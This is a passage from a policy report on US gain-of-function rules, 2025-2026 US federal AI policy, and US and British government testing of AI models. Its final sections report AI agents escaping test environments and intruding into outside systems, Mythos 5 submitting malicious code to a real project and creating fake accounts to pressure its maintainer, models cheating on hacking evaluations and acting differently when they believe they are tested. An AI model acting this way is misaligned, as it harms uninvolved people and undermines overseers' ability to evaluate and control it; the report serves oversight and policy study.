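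The weak point was that NIH, which wanted to fund good virology, decided which proposals to send to the panel. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reports that the panel saw only a handful and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. The panel never reviewed the NIH-funded work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics call that work a plain case of gain-of-function research, while NIH officials maintained that it did not meet the definition. Scientists still dispute whether the covid-19 virus came from a laboratory, but in either case an agency should not be the only judge of whether its own projects need outside review.

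The Biden administration's May 2024 policy put more experiments under special review, though funding agencies still decided which ones qualified. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that the policy was narrower than an earlier proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter control, gave it an A minus but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

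On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered a replacement policy within 120 days and a suspension of the most dangerous work in the meantime. That July, NIH suspended 40 projects. Even critics of gain-of-function research disliked the list, because it had almost no viruses and included bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public. According to Britschgi, Rutgers molecular biologist Richard Ebright accused NIH's virology staff of nullifying the order by not reporting their own projects. The staff may also have read the order's definition differently. Several experts had called its wording vague and too broad when it came out, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

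The new policy came more than ten months late. Under the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), approved on July 20, federal agencies may not fund research that seeks or is substantially likely to produce any of seven results, if these could seriously harm society. The results include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct one. The process has four main steps:

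1. Before applying for money, the lead scientist states in writing whether the project could produce one of these results.
2. If it could, the scientist and a committee at the institution weigh the risks and benefits and plan changes to the experiment that would prevent them.
3. A single government-wide body reviews the project and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
4. The funding agency makes the decision.

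The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists said there was no such risk, which addresses part of the problem with the 2017 panel. Violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Although the body is officially called an "independent third-party review body", it is not fully independent, because funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it. Two bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would have created an independent oversight board instead.

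In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first "explicit prohibition" on such research. But under a footnote to the definition, officials are to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the ban covers an experiment. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch as saying the policy could prove anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology's strategy chief said the country should invest in safer facilities and training rather than prohibit useful work.

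Agencies had until mid-November to issue instructions, and the 2025 suspensions stay in force until those instructions and the review body exist. Separately, in October NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, a ban that researchers said conflicted with the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

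The policy's reach still depends on federal money. Institutions that receive it must report risky projects even when others pay for them, but the policy only strongly encourages companies without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and warns that failing to do so may count against them if they apply later. The government acknowledges that a complete ban would need a new law. The policy also does not cover purely computational research, including the design of new pathogens, unless a foreign country or institution of concern is involved. The Federal Select Agent Program does bind private laboratories, but it relies on a list of known pathogens and toxins, which may not include newly designed ones.

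## United States federal policy toward AI companies, 2025 to 2026

As with pathogen research, President Trump has made most of his AI policy without new laws, using executive orders, contracts, leases and existing powers over exports. In 2025 these mostly helped AI companies. Apart from a dispute with the developer Anthropic, the administration began to restrain the companies only in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says that until then, officials had dismissed warnings about national security risks from AI and had mainly tried to override state safety laws.

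### Money, land and power

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, contains more than 90 recommendations. Most would help the industry, for example through faster permits, fewer federal rules and wider use of AI by government. The plan also recommends testing frontier models for national security risks and funding research on interpretability. It has no legal force, so Trump signed three executive orders on the same day to carry out parts of it.

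Under the White House order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose export packages that combine chips, models and applications, and federal agencies help the chosen groups with loans and diplomacy. Another order sped up permits for AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and opened federal land to them. The Energy Department picked four sites, including Oak Ridge and Idaho National Laboratory.

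The permitting order also revoked an order President Biden signed in January 2025. Biden had offered federal land too, but required companies leasing it to bring clean power and follow security guidelines. Trump offered the permits but asked for little of the extra security that IFP had wanted in return.

The main research programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. The Energy Department is to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform and use it to train AI models for problems such as fusion and new materials. Twenty-four organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed agreements in December to take part.

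The government has been less generous as a customer. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Civilian agencies paid almost nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic offered them a year of their chatbots for $1, Google asked 47 cents and xAI 42 cents. These prices bring in almost no revenue, so the companies probably want goodwill in Washington and federal workers who are used to their products. The third July order adds a political condition by requiring agencies to buy only language models that meet the administration's standard of ideological neutrality.

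| Support | Amount | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission awards announced in 2026 | More than $5 billion, partly from existing budgets | Annual spending laws |
| Stake of about 10% in Intel, 2025 | $8.9 billion | Grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, turned into shares |
| Loan to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft will buy | $1 billion | The Energy Department's lending powers |
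| Pentagon contracts with four AI developers | Up to $800 million in all | Power to buy prototypes outside the usual purchasing rules |
| Four Energy Department sites for data centres | Leases rather than cash | The department's powers over its own land |

The government's most unusual measure was its stake in Intel. In August 2025 it took shares in exchange for paying grants that Intel had won for chip factories but had not yet received. Trump argued that taxpayers should profit from the companies they subsidise. The 2022 Act does not clearly authorise buying shares, but Intel agreed to the deal, and few others would have standing to challenge it in court. The deal also ended most of Intel's obligations to reach construction milestones, which had been conditions of the grants. The government promised to vote with Intel's board on most questions.

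The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares and has taken a smaller stake in xLight, a start-up developing lasers for chipmaking. The administration has also negotiated a share of revenue from some chip sales to China. The department also licenses chip exports and runs the centre that tests AI models, so it gains financially from an industry that it restrains. The Atomic Energy Commission, despite its other faults, did not have this conflict.

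### The attempt to override state laws

Many AI companies wanted relief from state laws at least as much as they wanted money. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Supporters tried and failed to revive it through the annual defence bill that autumn.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it found onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. The order did not itself pre-empt, or override, any state law, because that requires an act of Congress or an agency using power that Congress gave it. The administration can still challenge state laws in court, and the Justice Department joined a suit by xAI against Colorado's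 law on discrimination by algorithms, according to Pillsbury, a law firm. Because such suits remove only one law at a time even if they succeed, the administration still needed Congress, where a bipartisan draft in June 2026 proposed to pre-empt certain state laws temporarily.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to insist on contracts that permitted any lawful use. The Pentagon thought a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation, and pointed out that the law already limits surveillance. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons alone, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI could do with personal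 data the government buys.

Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to agree. If it refused, he might label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to compel it to supply the Pentagon. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was essential to the military.

Anthropic refused, and on the day of the deadline Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to switch. That night, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. In March the Pentagon made the "supply-chain risk" label official, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Congress had created such labels for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage or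 spying.

The label threatened Anthropic much more than the loss of the contract did, because it could drive away other customers. The contract was worth $200 million over two years, which per year was less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, then running at about $14 billion as of February. Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and Amazon and Google, which host and sell Claude, are both military contractors. Anthropic argued that the law covered only work done under Pentagon contracts, but a cautious contractor might drop Claude anyway. The company told a court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year.

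In late March, a federal judge in California blocked the government's actions while the case continued, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In April, an appeals court in Washington denied the company's request to suspend a related designation under a different law.

By then many agencies had a reason to want Anthropic back, because Mythos could find flaws in their own systems. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that in early May the White House was writing guidance to let agencies get around the designation. The pressure had moved the Pentagon's business to a more willing supplier and shown other developers what could happen if they refused, but it had not made Anthropic drop its two conditions. A buyer that accounts for so little of a company's revenue has to threaten the company's other business to get its way, and even that is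 difficult if the buyer badly needs the product.

### The June order and the releases the government held up

The administration disagreed internally about how to respond to models like Mythos. In late May officials invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order, but Trump postponed the signing because he feared the order would weaken America's technological lead. He signed a nearly identical text on June 2, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

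The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) provides for pre-release review, meaning government examination of a model before its developer releases it. The process has four steps:

1. The NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify.
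3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get early access so that they can secure critical infrastructure.

The review period of up to 30 days runs until the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. News reports usually described it as a review of up to 30 days before public release. The review concentrates on hacking, and the order does not require tests for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

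Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, against Anthropic. It barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5, a Mythos-class model the company had released for general use on June 9, and from the more restricted Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as exporting it to that person's country.

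Anthropic said it could be sure of complying only by switching off both models for everyone. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, officials seem to have been worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, which they took more seriously than Anthropic did. The company called the order a misunderstanding. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* quotes it as saying that no frontier developer could release anything new if the government applied the same standard to its competitors. Outsiders had trouble judging who was right because the government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* also noted. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30.

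OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6. In late June, two White House offices asked it to limit the launch to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed, but told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, about two weeks after the request.

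### A framework that few people have read

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the review, and they finished on time. On August 4, officials went over the framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, who agreed to it. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Smaller developers therefore did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that developers of open models, which anyone can download, were mostly absent from the August 4 meeting. A coalition from the left and right asked the administration to release the text.

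There are good reasons to keep parts of the framework secret, since a published list of hacking tests would help developers train for them and show foreign spies what the NSA worries about. The case for withholding the timetable, the grounds for a decision or the partners' names seems weaker. Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, sued for the framework on September 1. On October 30 the government replied that all 30 relevant records, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. They included a seven-page document dated July 31 called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One exemption the government claimed protects its internal deliberations, which seems a poor fit for rules that officials have already discussed with the companies they apply to.

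### How voluntary is the review?

The administration says that developers do not need its permission to release models. When news outlets reported that OpenAI had received a green light for GPT-5.6, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The official cited a clause in the June order about "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

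That clause is narrower than the official made it sound. It means only that the section creating the review does not authorise a licensing system. The Commerce Department can still use export law against a company, as it did with Anthropic ten days after the order. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI had to answer the government's request. According to Tom's Hardware, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also telephoned Altman to warn him against releasing GPT-5.6 without prior approval. OpenAI could legally refuse the request, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its best products overnight.

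Officials now also help decide who gets early access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose which organisations received their strongest hacking models for defensive work. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the government must now approve their lists under a programme called Gold Eagle, though the White House calls participation voluntary. In September, the White House reportedly asked both companies to withhold new models from Britain's official testers until American systems were secure.

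Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. This is probably right for the most capable models. However, there are few known cases, and GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 both came before the August framework was ready. In each case, the government allowed the release after a delay of weeks. Outsiders cannot tell whether the finished process is more lenient, or what would happen to a company that declined to take part.

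The current arrangement also lacks the protections that usually come with licensing. A company that wants to build a reactor can read the NRC's criteria, ask for a hearing and appeal to a court, while an AI developer faces a classified threshold and a request by telephone. That gives officials flexibility when a model surprises them, but it also lets them treat a company they dislike more harshly than its rivals. The administration's feud with Anthropic makes it hard to dismiss the suspicion of such treatment, even if officials were sincerely concerned about the jailbreak. The day after the June directive, David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, publicly accused the company of recklessness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026).

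### The September accord

Over the summer several companies admitted that their models had broken into other people's computers. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into outside systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, went to the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. (He prefers that term, and the same day he ordered agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".)

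The accord calls for four layers of control from each developer, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The dates in the table come from a December 3 meeting between the companies and officials, which The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| Layer | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and behaviour in training and use, including hacking, biological and chemical risks | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
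| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Judge independently whether the controls work | Hired by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive everyone's reports and make sure the company acts on them | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The structure closely resembles how American public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee. But accounting checks get much of their force from law. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, despite its auditor having approved its accounts, Congress created a board to inspect auditors and required executives to certify their companies' figures, with prison as a possible penalty for false certification. Accountants also follow detailed common standards, while an AI auditor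 hired in December will have no agreed standard for judging whether a model is under control. Under the accord, the AI auditor reports to the company's own board rather than to a regulator. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, as Boeing chose and paid the staff who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA. A good auditor could still find serious problems, and a board that receives a damning written report will find it harder to claim in court that it didn't know.

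The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, set these dates. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Clayton previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission.

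The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle rapid progress in AI. It has asked the President's council of science advisers for a report on cyber security, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force has no regulatory powers of its own, but its members do. Staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, renamed CAISSI, now informally report to a White House office, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (PBS News, 2026).

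### Why companies ask for antitrust relief

The accord commits the companies to meet regularly and work out safety standards, but not to slow down. Agreeing among themselves to slow down could get them into legal trouble.

A developer that delays a product for extra months of testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait, and spending on security carries the same risk. An agreement among rivals to wait would solve this, but the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and a joint decision to hold back products closely resembles a cartel limiting supply. Customers who prove that such an agreement harmed them can recover three times their losses.

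A good motive is not a defence under antitrust law. In the 1970s, a society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, holding that the argument that competition was dangerous in engineering was one for Congress. Official encouragement does not help much either. In a 1940 case about oil prices, the Court decided that companies were not immune just because government officials had known about their scheme and gone along with it. Trump's signature on the accord therefore would not protect a side agreement to delay a model.

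Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Both can be right, because the legal risk depends on the subject of the talks. Competitors can usually share information about a security flaw or agree on how to test a model, but agreeing on a release date is much riskier.

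On September 18, eleven days before the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The plaintiffs will have to show that an agreement existed, not just that several executives voiced the same opinion. The law also generally protects companies that ask the government for regulation, even together. The case is weaker still because all four companies kept releasing models. But even a weak case can lead lawyers to forbid conversations that would have been legal.

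Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act already contains one for voluntary agreements that the president approves for national defence, and the first Trump administration used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Congress wrote that provision mainly to increase production, so using it to slow an industry down would be hard to justify. Regulators could also publish guidance or tell companies in advance that they do not intend to sue, but private plaintiffs could still do so. Most antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. An exemption wide enough to cover a slowdown could also let the leading companies protect their position. If they all agreed that models above a certain size were too dangerous to release, a newcomer with a better model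 might face pressure to comply.

### Should the companies police themselves?

Trump and his advisers think AI will matter more than the Industrial Revolution, and that rules written in Washington would let China take the lead. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Vance has said he would rather work with the companies than regulate them. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding". On this view, developers know their models better than any official does, and have every reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin them and lead to harsh laws. Self-policing is also quick. The six companies promised to hire auditors within about three months of signing, whereas most provisions of the strongest bill now before Congress would take effect 18 months after it passes. The accord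 also leaves open the possibility of making its measures law later.

Critics answer that the companies have already had a chance to act responsibly. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord contains no penalty for a company that dismisses such warnings again. It also leaves the commercial pressure unchanged, so a developer whose auditor finds a problem the week before a launch would still lose money by waiting.

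Others object mainly to the power officials hold in the absence of rules. Joe Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, supports rigorous testing of frontier models but argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release products and which customers may have them, without authorizing legislation or oversight from Congress or the public. He adds that this administration has already punished a developer for refusing to drop limits on how its technology is used. Publishing the framework would address only part of this complaint, because the June directive to Anthropic was not issued under it.

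These criticisms are compatible. The administration leaves safety inside the companies largely to their own promises, but has intervened abruptly when a finished model worried it. Auditors and board committees might reduce the need for such interventions by catching problems while a model is still in training. But officials would have to trust the results, and so far the accord gives them no right to see an auditor's report. Amodei, who signed the accord, told reporters it was only "a start".

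## Safety goals and government testing of AI models in the United States and Britain

To check developers' claims about their models independently, governments need their own testers. The United States and Britain each announced an AI Safety Institute for this purpose in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

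The two bodies agreed in April 2024 to test models together. They examined one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI later that year, and in July 2026 AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that trailed the best American ones at hacking. But they have become very different organisations.

| | CAISSI (United States) | AISI (Britain) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
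| Legal power to demand a model | None of its own | None |
| Access to models | Agreements with developers, and a role in the White House's review | Agreements with developers |
| Staff | Small, with recent departures | The largest testing team of any government AI body, by the British government's account |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Head | Acting director | Permanent chief executive |
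| Publication | Stopped releasing test reports by August 2026 | At least 15 posts from July to October 2026 |

Neither AISI nor CAISI can make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on developers' goodwill. CAISI formally does too, but it belongs to the department that issues export licences, and that department forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026. An American developer is therefore likely to think harder before refusing CAISI.

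Britain's position is weaker because most of the models it wants to test are American, and the White House can press developers to withhold them from Britain, as it reportedly did in September. AISI still has access to American models, and tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. But Britain could lose this access without any change in its own law or policy.

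### CAISSI loses its directors and moves toward the White House

The budget comparison comes from an Associated Press report of November 2026, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The report put CAISSI's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Both figures look about right. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the centre in its 2024 spending law, and AISI has given its own budget as roughly £66 million a year, a little over $80 million. The gap in spending on testing alone is probably smaller than eight to one, because AISI also pays for outside research and the US National Security Agency runs the classified hacking tests from its own budget.

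The centre has problems besides money. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in since. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

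In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. The officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

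Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, which the White House has mostly trusted to police itself. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly tried to keep its failed cooling tests quiet in 1971. Others argue that the centre gains influence because the White House already decides when to ask a company to delay a model. On this view, testers who work for the White House are more likely to be heard, and perhaps better funded, than testers in a standards laboratory with no permanent head.

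Both could turn out to be true, since the centre might shape every release decision while the public learns nothing about what it found. The best evidence of its independence would be whether it starts publishing again, and whether it ever publishes a result that the administration or a favoured company dislikes. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House science committee advanced a bill to write the centre into statute and authorise its funding. This could help a little, because a statutory body is harder to abolish or underfund, though the president's appointees would still run it.

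### How testers evaluate a model

Most government tests measure a dangerous ability, such as hacking or helping with a biological weapon. A hacking test usually goes like this:

1. Specialists write tasks with an answer that a computer can check. In a "capture the flag" task, for example, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a protected system. AISI had 95 of these at four levels of difficulty in the spring of 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.
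2. The developer switches off the safeguards that would make the model refuse. The testers want to know what it could do for someone who got around them.
3. The testers give the model tools and a budget of computing, and let it work alone.
4. They repeat the run, because the same model may succeed once and fail the next time.
5. They read the records of what the model did, to see how it got its result.

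The last step matters because models cheat on tests. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that finds the answer by exploiting a flaw in the test has shown some skill, but not the one the testers meant to measure.

The computing budget matters just as much. AISI found that raising it changes how capable a model appears, how hard a task it can solve and even how fast the field seems to be moving. A model that breaks into a system has shown that it can do so under the test conditions, but one that fails might have succeeded with a larger budget or better tools.

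### Zero Energy, December 2026

AISI's hardest test so far is Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network) belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range, which imitated a small and weakly defended company. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberate weak path for the model to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

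AISI and SpecterOps, an American security company, spent five months building the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network has separate zones for offices, administrators and researchers, with encrypted internal traffic and software that monitors each machine for attacks. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported that the model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login. It had to obtain a scrambled form of the main administrator's password in the research zone, which would give it control of the Windows computers there. The testers told it only the objective.

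| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

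A model that succeeded 78% of the time would succeed in twelve runs in a row only about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is very probably above 78%.

It is much less certain how well the model would do against a real company, because nobody was defending the simulated network. A real security team might notice an intruder within 15 hours and cut it off. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The models were supposed to have to break into the outer machines before reaching protected services, but a mistake in the router's settings let them skip that step. The network also had no cloud services or real users, which is unusual.

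Some of these conditions could also have made the task harder. Real networks have forgotten old machines and employees who click on bad links, and Zero Energy had neither. A human expert steering the model might have got through faster. The result is good evidence of how quickly the models improved between April and November, but poor evidence of how many real companies they could break into.

### An accident in the tester's own laboratory

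To find out the worst a model can do, testers remove its safeguards and ask it to attack something. In one such test in July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag task on a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on so that the model would have the tools of a real attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model acted outside the task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

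In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) called this a serious incident but said it caused no real-world harm. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that OpenAI's agents also took unauthorised actions in the institute's testing.

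There had been a warning in April, when an AI agent in a sealed AISI test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff. Isolating a model was evidently harder than it looked, even without internet access.

AISI published a report on August 4 and paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designs tests before resuming most of its work around the end of September. AISI responded quickly and openly, but it investigated its own accident, with a parallel study by the company whose model was involved. Britain has no AI equivalent of the American air-crash investigators, who are independent of both the airline and the regulator.

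In the follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation and also found a problem with testing itself. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

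The study recommends that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when a model believes it is in a simulation, because a model could hold that belief mistakenly when its actions have real consequences. Good behaviour is also harder to interpret when a model recognises a test, because the model may behave well only until the test ends.

### Has any government set a numerical safety goal?

Neither the American nor the British government has published a numerical limit on acceptable risk from AI like those for reactors and airliners, and no such limit from another government is widely known. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British policy. The first was that nobody had defined the harms and the acceptable risks, and the second was the lack of a legal power to obtain models.

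Twelve days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that all countries adopt the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Taken literally, "always" allows no failures, and no test could confirm that a system will never fail. The September accord between Trump and six developers requires controls and auditors but doesn't specify how much risk may remain with those controls in place. The White House's unpublished testing framework may set a numerical limit, but the June order that led to it is about which models hack well enough to need a review, not how often they may cause harm.

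Some laws do contain figures. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability for such an incident.

A usable goal would need at least three things.

A safety goal needs, among other things, a failure defined clearly enough for two inspectors to agree on whether it has happened. "Loss of control" is too vague. "An AI agent enters a computer system that its user had no right to enter" is much better, and several developers reported cases of this in 2026.

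A safety goal also needs a measure of exposure, such as flight hours in aviation. For AI, the measure might be hours worked by agents. If a government allowed one break-in per 10 million agent-hours and agents worked a billion hours a year, the goal would permit 100 break-ins a year, or 300 if use tripled. Because AI use is growing so fast, a limit on the yearly total may protect people better than a limit on the rate. The American goal for nuclear reactors works roughly this way, limiting the yearly risk to a person living near the plant.

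The third is incident data. AISI's figure of 9 runs out of 43, about 21%, came from one model that had its safeguards off and was instructed to hack, so it is almost no guide to ordinary use. To measure ordinary use, a government would need incident reports from every developer, along with the number of hours their agents worked. The committee also listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among its ten gaps.

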